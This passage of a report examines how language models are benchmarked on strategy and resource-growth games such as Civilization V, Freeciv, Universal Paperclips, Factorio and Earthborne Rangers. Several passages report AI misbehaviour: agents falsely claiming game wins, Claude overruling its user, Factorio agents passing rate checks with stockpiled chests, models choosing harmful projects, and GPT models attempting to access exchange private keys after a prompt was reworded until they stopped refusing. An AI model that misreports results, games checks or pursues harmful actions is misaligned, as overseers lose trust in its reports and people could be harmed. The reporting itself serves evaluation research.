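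The running score displayed every turn is one way around this, but it mostly counts what a player has now. A player can raise it in ways that lead to a loss later, as the early Freeciv learner did by producing units instead of founding cities. Final scores may not help much either, since Andrews and colleagues could not use them to tell the four models apart in the *Civilization VI* games.

Researchers have tried two better measures. One is to estimate each player's chance of winning from the state of the game, and the other is to save a position and play on from it several times.

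### A strategist with scripted staff

In the *Civilization V* benchmark, a language model sets the strategy and scripts carry it out. The benchmark runs on an earlier system, which Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Vox Deorum*. A player may have about ten cities and 50 units by the middle of a game, so asking a model about each one would be slow and expensive. Instead, the model reads a summary of the game once per turn and sets the priorities.

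The scripts make the detailed decisions by searching through and weighing the options, and the model's settings change the weights. For example, a strategy called "LosingMoney" gives less weight to expanding the army and more to constructing buildings that earn money. The scripts come from Vox Populi, a fan-made modification that greatly improves the game's computer players.

This division of labour is older than language models. *Terra Nova* (2025) describes a program from 2010 that learned to play *Civilization IV* by choosing among four styles of play, which a pre-programmed controller carried out.

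Chen and colleagues compared three strategists over 2,327 four-player games. The scripts set their own strategy in 919 games, GPT-OSS-120B set it in 983 and GLM-4.6 in 425. After adjusting for civilization, GPT-OSS-120B's win rate was 2.65 percentage points below the scripts' (p = 0.18) and GLM-4.6's was 1.61 points below (p = 0.53). Both differences could easily be chance. Civilization had a far larger effect, with Songhai raising the win rate by 31.7 points and Babylon lowering it by 19.

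The two models and the scripts won about equally often but played differently. GPT-OSS-120B pursued conquest much more than the scripts did. GLM-4.6 changed its strategy about 14 times per 100 turns, compared with 52 for the scripts. The models also tended to overestimate their position, sometimes choosing the strategy for finishing off a beaten enemy when they were losing the war.

This setup doesn't test whether a model can spot an undefended settler or decide which unit should move first. The model can't declare war or propose a treaty. It can only make the scripts more or less likely to do so, and they may start a war before it is ready. The summary reports everyone's progress towards victory, so the model doesn't have to remember to check on its rivals, which models failed to do in *Civilization VI*. A good result in *Vox Deorum* therefore shows that a model can set sensible priorities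 for scripts to carry out, but not that it could run the whole empire.

### Estimating the chance of victory

For the *Civilization V* benchmark, published in April 2026, Chen and colleagues ran 307 eight-player games with seven language models. They also ran 194 games between scripted players, and 50 games that included a "null" player, which kept its strategic settings at the baseline and picked technologies and policies at random.

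They used these 551 games to train programs that estimate each player's chance of winning. Each training example covered one turn of one game and contained 23 facts about each player, such as food output, votes in the World Congress and the number of the leader's technologies that the player lacked. Most of the programs also received the share of the game that had passed. The correct answer was the player who eventually won.

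The researchers' preferred program is a small neural network that looks at all the players together. It gives each player *i* a number, u(i), for the strength of their position, and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 100%:

P(i wins) = e^u(i) ÷ (the sum of e^u(j) over all players j)

Training rewards the network for giving the eventual winner a high probability. To make sure the network was not just memorizing games, the researchers split the games into five groups and tested it on each group after training it on the other four.

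A player's standing in a game is the average of these estimates over all turns, weighted toward later turns and measured relative to the strongest player. In 146 of the 551 games, the player with the best average did not win, for instance because another player won a surprise science victory. The researchers corrected the standings in those games to put the winner first. They then adjusted for the effect of each civilization and converted the standings into ratings.

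### Three checks on the estimates

Chen and colleagues first checked how well the estimates predicted the winner. The table compares the preferred network with simpler methods.

| Method | AUC (higher is better) | Log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Giving every player the same chance | 0.500 | 0.377 |
| In-game score alone | 0.825 | 0.291 |
| Simple statistical model with 23 facts | 0.841 | 0.280 |
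| Preferred network | 0.865 | 0.260 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen winner's position gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen loser's. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes. Overall, the network predicted only modestly better than the score, but the score predicted well only when the winner won by conquest. It did poorly for other kinds of victory because those winners often don't lead on score. All the methods that use game data became more accurate as the games went on.

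The second check was whether the estimates depended on factors that plausibly matter in the game. In the simple statistical model, trailing the leader in technology lowered a player's estimated chances most, and a high share of the total score raised them most. The preferred network relied on growth, score and diplomatic influence, but surprisingly little on military information, even in games that ended in conquest. Chen and colleagues suggest that the score already reflects military strength, and that data from one turn can't show which way a war is going.

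For the third check, they calculated the ratings separately with each of seven estimators. The rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.925 (1 would mean identical rankings). This agreement is only limited evidence that the ratings are accurate, because all seven estimators learned from the same games and could make the same mistakes.

None of these checks covers a player unlike those in the data. A much better player with an unfamiliar plan might appear to be losing until shortly before winning.

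### How the models ranked

Each model played in two setups, reading the full report on the game in one and GPT-OSS-120B's summaries of the cities, military and events in the other. The scripted strategist has 1500 points on the rating scale.

| Model | Rating with full report | Rating with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1436 | 1503 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1497 | 1398 |
| Qwen-3.5 | 1421 | 1496 |

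The best rating in each row and the 1491 that MiniMax-M2.5 scored with summaries are all statistically indistinguishable from the scripts' 1500. No model consistently beat the scripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released in 2025, and much stronger models have come out since, so these ratings are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

The null player's rating was 1339, which is 161 points below the scripted strategist's. On the usual chess scale, that gap means the null player would still finish ahead about 28% of the time. Strategy clearly matters, but a player with almost none can still compete because the scripts fight its wars and run its cities.

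The scaffold's summaries lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by more than half of the 161-point gap between a competent strategist and an aimless one. The reason is unclear. Models could tell the summarizer what to focus on, and those that often did so tended to benefit more from the summaries, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did so often and got worse.

Some of the ratings needed many games to settle. With the full report, Qwen-3.5's rating started at around 1550 and fell to about 1425 after 50 to 60 games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played only 28 games in each setup, although its rating with the full report settled within 20 games.

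Chen and colleagues also recorded how each model tried to win. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 65% of its time pursuing a science victory with the full report and 78% with summaries. The two versions often played in the same game, so they hindered each other. MiniMax-M2.5 favoured culture but had its best rating when it mainly pursued diplomacy. That rating came from only 15 games, and the model may have turned to diplomacy when it was already doing well there.

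Most models switched to pursuing a different kind of victory two to six times per game, compared with about 20 times for the scripts. The models usually switched when their estimated chance of winning was already below the one-in-eight average. They may have reacted too late, or they may have sensibly stuck with a plan until it had clearly failed. Researchers could test this by reloading the same position and comparing the results with and without an earlier switch.

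### Positions where the score misleads

*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, the October 2026 study of a Freeciv agent, uses this kind of replay to measure how often the score misleads. Its researchers call two positions, A and B, a *scoreboard trap* when:

score(A) > score(B), but Y(A) < Y(B)

Y is the average outcome when the game continues from that position. For Freeciv, the researchers averaged eight replays. They compared positions from different games that were at most ten turns apart, and ignored pairs whose outcomes were too close to tell which was better.

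They found traps in all eight games they studied:

| Game | Visible score | Share of pairs that are traps |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Lead in the race around the board | 8% |
| Catan | Public victory points | 14% |
| Chess | Value of the pieces left | 16% |
| Hearts | Penalty points so far | 18% |
| Freeciv | In-game score | 26% |
| 2048 | Running score | 31% |
| Go on a small board | Area held | 39% |
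| Othello | Lead in discs | 68% |

In Othello, the player with fewer discs on the board was usually in the better position. In Freeciv, the score was most misleading near the start. Traps made up 55% of pairs in the first tenth of the game and 8% in the last tenth.

Some of these traps could reflect better starting land on one of the two maps. To rule this out, the researchers also compared games that their own agent had played from the same start. Traps still made up 18% to 23% of those pairs up to turn 69 and 7% to 10% after that, so better land can't explain them all.

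The Freeciv study uses final score, not victory, as its outcome. It shows that a high score now can lead to a lower score later, but its outcome measure can't identify players who finish with a high score and still lose. Chen and colleagues found many such players in *Civilization V*.

Traps also mislead language models. Given a text description of both positions, five leading models picked the better one in only 26% to 34% of traps, compared with about 80% of ordinary pairs. Warning them that scores can mislead raised their accuracy on traps only to between 32% and 38%. If 26% of all pairs are traps, GPT-6 Astra, the best of the five without the warning, would be right about 69% of the time overall, which is worse than the 74% it would get by always choosing the higher score.

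### Training an agent on replays

Playing ahead from a position is an old technique in these games. *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2014) describes a program that used the *Civilization II* manual to play Freeciv and simulated 500 continuations at each step. That takes a lot of computing, so the 2026 researchers trained a small language model to predict the results instead.

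They gave this judge 10,800 pairs of positions, each labelled to show which position had led to the higher final score. On new games, it was right on 77.5% of traps and 88% of ordinary pairs. On traps from games with different rules, its accuracy fell to 59%.

To turn the judge into a reward, the researchers had it compare the current position with a few others whose final scores they knew. If it rated the position above about half of them, the position's value, Φ, was the middle of those final scores. A simplified version of the reward for a decision is:

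reward = Φ(position after the decision) − Φ(position before it)

A decision can therefore earn a reward even if it lowers the current score, as long as the judge predicts that it will raise the score later. The final score also counts, so the agent can't succeed just by getting high ratings from the judge.

The agent, a separate small model called Qwen3-8B, practised the last 20 turns of saved games, then the last 40, the last 80 and finally all 120. In the 80-turn phase, training with the judge's reward improved the final score by 8.9 points, compared with 5.0 for a reward based only on the final score and 0.8 for one based on the running score.

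In the 120-turn phase, the judge's reward produced a gain of 2.8 points, compared with 4.9 for the running score. The judge's reward barely distinguished good positions from bad ones before turn 30. The researchers therefore used a different reward at first and switched to the judge around turn 35, which raised the gain to 5.2 points.

These gains are measured from different starting points, and the advantage had almost disappeared by the end of training. The best agent trained with a mixed reward averaged 23.35 points in full games, compared with 23.29 for the agent trained on the running score alone. Training of any kind made a much bigger difference, since the same model scored 7.4 without it, or 13.2 with the best of five prompting methods. The replay-based reward helped in the middle of the game, but the study doesn't show that it produces a better player overall.

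### One position judged in three ways

In a hypothetical two-player game, Egypt has a large army, 30 technologies and a score of 300 at turn 100. Greece has spent its money on universities, so it has 36 technologies but a score of only 250.

Suppose an estimator rates each position with the made-up formula u = score ÷ 100 + technologies ÷ 4. Egypt gets 3 + 7.5 = 10.5, and Greece gets 2.5 + 9 = 11.5. The probability formula then gives Greece a 73% chance of winning. But Egypt captures the Greek capital on turn 140 and goes on to win.

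| Measure | Egypt | Greece |
|---|---|---|
| Score at turn 100 | 300 | 250 |
| Estimated chance of victory at turn 100 | 27% | 73% |
| Final result | Win | Loss |

The score and the final result both favour Egypt, but this doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, since outcomes with a 27% chance are common. It also doesn't show that Greece was wrong to build universities. Greece may have had a good plan and bad luck, or may have neglected its defences after turn 100.

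A better check would be to reload turn 100 and play the rest of the game 1,000 times. If the estimate is right, Greece should win about 730 times, give or take 28. In a similar test described in *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), researchers paused eight Freeciv games at turn 60 and continued each one 1,000 times to turn 210.

Even replaying a position 1,000 times measures only how it turns out for the players used in the replays. Scripted players might leave the Greek capital undefended every time, whereas a good human player would build walls and win the space race. The Freeciv study has the same limitation, because its figures come mostly from games that the built-in players finished.

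### What beating the built-in opponents establishes

Most results so far measure language models against built-in opponents, so they depend on how good those opponents are, including the bonuses they get from the difficulty setting. According to a table on the fan site CivFanatics, the opponents on Deity in *Civilization V* start with an extra settler and four free technologies, and pay half price for units and buildings. At every difficulty level, they also receive the bonuses that a human player would get on an easy setting.

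An agent that wins on Deity has overcome its opponents' large head start. This probably takes good economic management, but the agent may also have exploited predictable behavior by the scripted opponents, for instance by luring their armies into the same trap in every war.

The designers may not have wanted these opponents to play as well as possible. Before a 2008 talk, Soren Johnson (2008), the lead designer of *Civilization IV*, distinguished "good" AI, which tries to beat the player, from "fun" AI, which is part of the game's design. One question for the talk was "Do we even want the AI to win?" In *Playing to Lose*, a later Designer Notes post about the talk, Johnson places the AI in *Civilization* somewhere between the two.

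Johnson also planned to argue that *Civilization* could never have a "fair" difficulty level, at which the computer plays the same game as the person. If so, no level is a natural threshold for human-level play, not even Prince, where the models won their three games of *Civilization VI*.

The *Civilization V* benchmark avoids part of this problem. The same scripts move the units for the language models and for their scripted rivals, so a model can't gain an advantage by moving units better. A rating near 1500 means the model sets priorities about as well as rules that fans have refined for over a decade. It doesn't show how either would do against a person, because no people played.

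Chen and colleagues designed the ratings so that people could be added later by playing only some of the opponents. If experienced players using the same controls reached 1800, the models' ties with the scripts would look like a modest achievement. If those players scored near 1500 too, the controls might be too limited for good strategists to do better, in which case the benchmark could not test for mastery.

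## Universal Paperclips and other resource-growth games

In resource-growth games, the player tries to turn a small stock of resources into a large one, usually without an opponent. These games therefore mostly avoid the difficulty of judging a win over scripted opponents.

Game designer Frank Lantz released the browser game *Universal Paperclips* in 2017. He based it on a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, without hating people. Bostrom's point was that great intelligence does not guarantee sensible goals. In the game, the player is the AI. Warren (2026), in *Universal Paperclips Turns AI Doom Into a Meditation*, describes the game as a playable version of the thought experiment, about six hours long.

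### From one button to the whole universe

Universal Paperclips begins with a button that makes one paperclip. The player sets the price, initially 25 cents, and public demand rises as the price falls. This phase tests whether the player can find the price that earns the most money rather than the one that sells the most clips. If ten clips a second sell at 10 cents and seven at 20 cents, the higher price earns $1.40 a second instead of $1.

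The player spends the money on wire, marketing and AutoClippers, machines that make clips automatically. The first AutoClipper costs $5 and makes about one clip per second. Wire costs about 2 cents per clip at the start, so at a price of 25 cents the machine pays for itself after 22 clips, if they all sell. Each further machine costs more, and all of them stop when the wire runs out. This part of the game tests whether the player reinvests early and notices what is limiting production.

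The player next invests in computing. As production grows, the AI earns points of "trust", which the player can use to add processors or memory. Processors generate "operations" faster, and memory lets the player store more of them to use on projects. One unit of memory holds 1,000 operations, so a player who adds only processors can never complete a project that requires 7,500. The player has to plan for what future projects will require. The player can also put some money into investments at three levels of risk.

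This part of the game ends when the player releases the "HypnoDrones", which wipes out humanity. After that, money no longer matters. Harvester drones gather matter, wire drones turn it into wire, factories turn the wire into clips, and solar farms power everything. The slowest step limits production, so the player has to look for the bottleneck again after every purchase.

Finally, the player launches space probes that copy themselves, and divides a limited number of points among eight abilities, including speed, self-replication and protection from hazards. If each probe makes *b* copies per period and a share *d* of the probes is lost, the fleet changes as follows:

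probes next period = probes now × (1 + b − d)

In a made-up example, a fleet of probes adds 10% per period through replication but loses 12%, so it shrinks by 2%. Moving a design point from replication to protection might change these rates to 8% and 4%. The fleet would then grow by 4% per period, or about fiftyfold in 100 periods. This phase tests whether the player sees that slower copying can produce faster growth. Some probes also turn against the player, so the player must keep a few points for combat.

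Most of these decisions involve giving up something now to produce more later. *AllocBench* (2026) isolates that choice in a ball-collecting game and a maths test, where an agent must decide whether to build a tool or carry on by hand. It found a large gap between making this choice in the abstract and having to create the tool.

### The trials of 2024

In 2024, a programmer built PaperclipGPT, a bot that sent GPT-4 a text description of Universal Paperclips and carried out the action it chose. The first version played badly. It got stuck raising and lowering the price, and it never bought processors or memory, even when the prompt encouraged it to try new things.

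The programmer then had GPT-4 weigh the pros and cons of every available action, plan five different actions at a time and write a short note on what each one did. This version made about 636,000 clips in 40 minutes and had passed a million when the programmer stopped it at 45 minutes. The run cost about $20. A finished game produces roughly 10^55 clips, so GPT-4 was still near the beginning. The prompt also told it to invest heavily in production and not to worry much about unsold clips, so part of the strategy came from the programmer.

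*When you give a Claude a mouse* (Mollick, 2024) describes an October 2024 test of a new version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots and moving the mouse. The AI researcher Ethan Mollick gave it the game's address and told it to win. Claude made more than 100 moves without asking a question. It predicted that new options would appear at 50 clips and changed its plan when that proved wrong.

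Claude also sensibly tried higher prices, but it misread the results and chose the price with the highest demand instead of the highest revenue. When Mollick told it to raise the price, it did, then made the same mistake and overruled him. After a crash, Mollick hinted that it should use its abilities as a computer, and Claude wrote a program to play the game. The program didn't quite work, so Claude went back to clicking, this time without the pricing error.

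A second crash ended the trial, and Claude declared victory. The Decoder's *AI researcher tests Claude's ability to play humanity-destroying game with mixed results* quotes Claude's explanation that it had won by "reaching a significant milestone". Mollick had intervened several times and did not report a final score, so the trial doesn't measure how well Claude played.

### Where results stand in 2026

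Two later projects turned *Universal Paperclips* into a benchmark. In the Paperclip Benchmark, a model reads technical documentation and writes a JavaScript program that plays the game. The program has access only to what a player would see and can only click buttons. Its developers call the results so far "underwhelming". They run all the tests themselves and do not accept submissions. A model may understand the game's economy and still score poorly because of a programming error, such as clicking the wrong button.

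In the other project, paperclip-bench, each model plays one run in a browser, so a little luck or a browser crash could decide the ranking.

There appears to be no careful comparison of the leading models of late 2026 on *Universal Paperclips*, but their results in other games suggest that the difficulties of 2024 are out of date. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* reports that the model finished *Portal*, a 3D puzzle game, without a walkthrough. In *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon*, Hawking (2026) describes four Gemini 4 agents that wrote 2,783 programs and completed *Minecraft* in just over a day, at a cost of about $520. *Universal Paperclips* requires neither 3D vision nor fast reactions, so models like these could probably finish it.

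The AI Village is a project in which agents with their own computers share a group chat. Binksmith's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* reports that seven agents there from the GPT-5 era spent a week trying to complete as many games as possible and won none. Claude Opus 4.1 claimed a win at Mahjong Solitaire without matching a single pair of tiles, so testers can't rely on an agent's own account of its score.

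In June 2026, the organizers told a newer group of agents to play without code or solvers. Claude Opus 4.6 won twelve games, according to AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026), a summary written by another Claude model. The agents chose their own games in both weeks, and many of the later wins were in text adventures and simple card or word games, so they are not a controlled comparison.

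### How the scoring unit changes the ranking

Paperclips keep accumulating while the player does nothing, so the ranking can depend on whether testers count clips per action or clips per second. Suppose two models play for 20 minutes, with wire purchases automated. The first buys a few machines and then sleeps for nearly all of the remaining time. The second acts every five seconds and keeps improving its factory. With made-up production figures, the results might be:

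| | Sleeping model | Busy model |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 10 | 240 |
| Clips made | 60,000 | 360,000 |
| Clips per action | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| Clips per second | 50 | 300 |

The sleeping model is four times better by the first measure and six times worse by the second. Clips per action rewards waiting, since the model could raise its score further just by sleeping longer. A tester who pays for every action might still have good reason to value a player that needs few of them.

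Scoring by clips per second penalizes both the sleeping model and a model that plans well but responds slowly. The slower model's score could rise if its developer bought faster computers, even if its decisions didn't improve. Testers could instead pause the game while the model thinks. KOCPC, a technology site, reports that *Portal* was paused this way during GPT-6 Astra's run. Pausing removes the penalty for slow thinking, so testers would also need to report how much the thinking cost.

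A fixed deadline affects when a player should stop investing. Late in *Universal Paperclips*, machines cost clips instead of money. If a machine costs 500 clips and makes ten per minute, a player who is scored on the clips left at the end should buy it only if more than 50 minutes remain. If the score is all the clips ever made, buying the machine doesn't lower it. A model that stops investing near the end could therefore be playing well or failing to plan, depending on which score the tester uses.

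Games that reward waiting can also make weak agents look better than they are. In the first AI Village contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro made some of its best progress in *Progress Knight*, where players earn currency mainly by waiting. It had tried more than 19 games and given up on most after mistaking its own misclicks for bugs. Binksmith thinks the model found a suitable game by luck.

### Factorio and the problem of stored goods

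*Factorio*, in which players build automated factories on a randomly generated map, has been studied more systematically. In *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025), six language models played by writing short Python programs. In the open-ended version, each model tried to build the largest factory it could with up to 5,000 programs. The score was the value of everything the model produced, which has no upper limit and is meant to prevent saturation.

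Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best median score over eight runs, about 293,000, while Llama-3.3-70B scored about 55,000. Claude was the only model that consistently put resources into research, which slows production at first. The benefit came after about 3,000 steps, when it began using electric mining drills and its score rose from 200,000 to 300,000. Gemini 2.0 once spent 100 steps making more than 300 wooden chests by hand.

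These results support using growth games to test planning, because an investment that was a disadvantage at first eventually raised the score. They are weaker evidence of how the models compare with people. The researchers outperformed the models in the same amount of game time but did not collect a formal human baseline.

*Factorio* tasks can also be hard to score. Some require a factory to produce goods at a set rate, such as 16 iron gears per minute. In a September 2025 update to the *Factorio Learning Environment*, newer models completed some of the harder tasks for the first time, but many did so by carrying materials by hand and storing them in chests. A full chest can keep a factory running for a while after its supply has stopped, so the factory may pass a short check even if it can't sustain the required rate.

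The researchers therefore make the agent leave its factory alone for 60 seconds before they test the rate. This catches factories that need constant attention, but not those with enough stored material to last longer. They suggest that higher targets would make passing by hand impossible.

*Factoriax* (2026), a simpler imitation of *Factorio*, uses a deadline instead. In its first benchmark, Easy Rocket, no product needs more than two production steps, and a single tile of ore holds all the material required. An agent with enough time could therefore make every part by hand, but it has to build a factory to finish the rocket by the deadline.

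### How the game compares with Civilization

*Universal Paperclips* is a much narrower test than *Civilization*. For most of the game there are no rivals, so the player doesn't have to predict an opponent's plans or balance defense against development. Rebel probes appear in the last phase, but they don't negotiate or form alliances. A model could finish the game and still fail to notice in *Civilization* that a rival was about to win a cultural victory.

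The best path is also mostly the same in every game. Wire prices and investments vary, but the projects and their effects do not. Players have published detailed guides that a model could follow directly, whereas in *Civilization* it would have to adapt the advice to a new map. Testers could check whether a model is relying on a guide by changing the costs and effects of projects between runs.

This narrowness is useful for some purposes. The game has a definite end, so testers can compare how long different players take to reach it. It can also help explain why a model loses to its neighbours in *Civilization*. If the model grows its factory well in *Universal Paperclips*, the problem is more likely to be dealing with rivals than managing growth.

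### Planning growth and pursuing a harmful goal

Because of its story, people have also used the game to test whether a model will object to a harmful goal. In PaperclipGPT, the game offered GPT-4 a project called Hypno Harmonics, which uses "neuro-resonant frequencies" to influence customers. GPT-4 chose it without raising any ethical concern.

The programmer then tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three versions of the prompt. One offered Hypno Harmonics, and the other two offered invented projects, one to hack a cryptocurrency exchange and one to start a third world war. All three versions described the factory as real. Every model chose every harmful project on the first or second attempt. When the programmer asked why they had chosen the war, all three answered that they had known the situation was simulated.

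To check this, the programmer told the models that they now had access to a real computer and to an unsecured file store containing the exchange's private keys, and asked them to carry out the hacking project. GPT-4 and GPT-4o each issued commands to access the store in all five trials. Claude refused in all five, although it had made the same choice as the GPT models in the game.

The comparison between the models is weaker than it looks, because the programmer had reworded the prompt until the GPT models stopped refusing, and another wording might have worked on Claude. Five trials are also very few, since a model that complied 40% of the time would refuse all five about 8% of the time.

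A high score in *Universal Paperclips* does not show that a model would cause harm to reach a goal. People who enjoy the game wipe out humanity in it too, and nobody concludes that they are dangerous. The game also hides the consequences of some choices. Its description of the HypnoDrones project is only "A new era of Trust", so a player who selects it may not know what will happen.

A low score does not show that a model plans badly. A player has to release the HypnoDrones to get beyond the first part of the game, so a model that refused on principle would score no better than one that never worked out how to continue. A model could also pursue a harmful goal eagerly but plan too poorly to achieve it. Competence and misconduct can also occur together, as when Claude Opus 4.6 made the most money in a simulated vending-machine business partly by avoiding refunds, according to TechRadar's *Claude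 surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

Testers could separate the two questions by writing a second version of the game with identical numbers and a harmless story, perhaps about planting a forest. A model's score on that version would measure how well it plans growth. If the model did much worse with the original story, testers could check its records to see whether it had refused a project or played badly.

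## Whether models learn an unfamiliar game or draw on their training

A model that finishes *Universal Paperclips* quickly may have worked out how the game's economy grows, or it may have been trained on a guide. Its score would be the same either way. However, a model that relies on guides should do well at tasks people have written about at length and badly at others, while one that learns as it plays should be able to improve at both.

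A player can also do well without recalling anything or practising. Someone who is good at chess may read the rules of an unfamiliar board game and win the first match by thinking ahead. A good score at an unfamiliar game is therefore evidence against recall, but not evidence of learning.

### How to measure learning

An obscure game leaves a model little to recall, and counting only the last few attempts lets it try strategies that may fail.

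Fixing in advance which attempts count also keeps testers from mistaking luck for progress. Suppose a player learns nothing and scores 4, 6 or 8 in every game with equal probability. The player's first game averages 6 points, but the best of ten games averages almost 8. A tester who compared the two would report a gain of almost two points that was due entirely to luck.

In EBR-bench, its test based on *Earthborne Rangers*, Epoch AI avoids this by comparing one pair of games with another. In one run, the model plays eight practice games and then two that count. In a separate run, it plays only two games and knows that both count. The difference is the model's learning score:

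learning score = best of two games after practice − best of two games without practice

A model that scores 3 without practice and 10 with it has learned a lot, even though it is still a weaker player than a model that scores 12 with or without practice and has learned nothing. The measure is less useful for strong players, since a model that starts at 18 out of 21 can gain at most three points.

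CL-BENCH, by Parth Asawa and colleagues, applies a similar idea to tasks including database queries, disease forecasting and strategy games. It measures how much an agent improves with experience, which separates what the agent learned from what the model could already do. According to *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*, agents that kept their earlier experience in their input text did better than agents with specially designed memory products.

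### The July 2026 results

*Earthborne Rangers* is a card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness. Epoch AI uses only the first five in-game days of a 20-to-25-day campaign, and an experienced person needs two to four hours to play them. The score is the number of objectives completed, out of 21, and players have to discover the objectives themselves. Models get the rules, a tool for looking up cards, a map and a place to keep notes.

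In its July 2026 report, Epoch AI found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs. All three completed far fewer of the 21 objectives than one experienced person, who had completed 20. Epoch AI still expected the models to beat many newcomers, who it guessed would complete between zero and eight objectives on their first attempt. Scores had risen modestly over the previous year, but only because newer models started out better.

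The models were weakest at managing *fatigue*. A player starts each day with a deck of 24 cards, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Hostile animals and obstacles cause fatigue, which removes cards from the deck. Expert players deal with these threats using few resources before they pursue an objective, but the models often pursued the objective without dealing with the threats first.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
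|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random moves | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The figures fit a simple formula:

rounds per day = 24 ÷ (1 + fatigue per round)

A player uses up one card per round even when nothing goes wrong. Measured by fatigue, the two models were about halfway between random and expert play. But each further reduction in fatigue adds more rounds than the last, so the models gained only about a quarter of the extra rounds that an expert gets compared with random play.

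The models also wasted much of their practice. Players build a new deck before each playthrough, and the main choices alone (four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles) allow 32 types of deck. The first 24 playthroughs in a run of 30 are practice, so a model could try a different type each time without penalty. But each model played the type it used most in between half and all of its practice games. Newer models did not experiment more, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as the newer Opus 4.8. In some runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended its last few practice games as fast as it could to reach the ones that counted.

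Epoch AI then gave the models a guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of, including the lessons they had failed to learn. With it, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a good strategy as well as finding one. The guide was part of the problem, since a later version with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions helped more. Still, the result suggests that having read a strategy guide in training helps a model less than one might fear if the model can't handle the basic tactics.

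### Models that improve with practice

The July findings are now out of date. That month, Epoch AI recruited people to play the game and promised a bonus to anyone who completed ten objectives, a level it described as "better than AI". By the autumn, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models completed more objectives on average than the median person and occasionally matched the best.

GPT-6 Astra's use of an overpowered card shows how hard it can be to tell whether a high score reflects learning. The card let a player bypass much of the fatigue and travel that make the game difficult. Earlier models had used it too, but never to its full potential. Epoch AI says the internet has little useful advice on playing this version of the game well, so GPT-6 Astra probably did not recall the trick from its training. It may have discovered the trick through practice, or by reading the card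 before its first game.

The learning scores are better evidence. In late July, they were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Benjamin Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* then identified Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs, gaining almost as much as people did. Opus 5.5's earlier gain came in only one setting, which may be why Ou does not count it. GPT-6 Astra is not among the three either, despite its high scores.

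The comparison with people is not exact. People cannot forget the game and start again, so Epoch AI calculates a person's learning score from the first two and last two games of the same run. Participants knew that their early games would not count and may have taken them less seriously, which would exaggerate their improvement, but Epoch AI reviewed the records and found that they had made an earnest effort. On the other hand, some participants already had experience with the game, so they had less to learn.

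A model's results also depend on how its record of past play is stored. Ten playthroughs produce more text than fits in a model's working memory, so the software periodically condenses the record, a step called *compaction*. Epoch AI compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with waiting until working memory was about 90% full. With earlier compaction, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or almost three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

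Models can also write notes, but their notes in July were poor. Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark, found that the notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. It recommended forcing models to reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined, because it wants to know whether models do this on their own. It accepts that models might learn more in a different setup, so its scores probably underestimate what models can learn.

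More recent models take better notes. ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra invent a compact notation for objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans while it played the small games of ARC-AGI-3. Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra's run cost less with the software that preserved its hidden reasoning ($19,000) than without it ($26,000).

### Slay the Spire and its sequel

*Slay the Spire* is a much better-known card game than *Earthborne Rangers*. A single player fights a series of enemies, drawing a hand of cards each turn and spending limited energy to play them. Between fights, the player chooses a route on a branching map and adds cards to the deck. After one defeat, the player has to start again from the beginning.

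In Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark, models play by clicking on the screen. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these win rates:

| Game and difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | Top human players (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| *Slay the Spire*, easiest | 98% | not given |
| *Slay the Spire*, hardest | 17% | 85% |
| *Slay the Spire 2*, hardest | 35% | 95% |

GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of its runs at the original's hardest setting, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra, and the other models won almost none. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win at all.

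Models know a lot about the original game from training because it came out nearly a decade ago. To check how much that knowledge matters, Epoch AI used the sequel, which came out only in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra won more often in the sequel, but the sequel's hardest setting is also easier, so the two win rates are not directly comparable.

Comparing GPT-6 Astra with top players in each game is inconclusive because the result depends on the measure. The model wins a fifth as often as they do in the original and more than a third as often in the sequel, which makes it look stronger at the sequel. But when win rates approach 100%, odds (wins divided by losses) are often a fairer measure. The top players' odds are about 28 times the model's in the original and 35 times in the sequel, which makes the model look slightly weaker at the sequel. Neither measure shows the sharp drop in the sequel that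 one would expect if the model depended entirely on memorized advice about the original.

The sequel is also more familiar than its release date suggests. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026), an account of a trial soon after the release, notes that it keeps the original's core loop. According to Bayjinger, some of the sequel's best players have spent a thousand hours on the original and say the experience carries over quite directly. A model's knowledge of the original could carry over in the same way.

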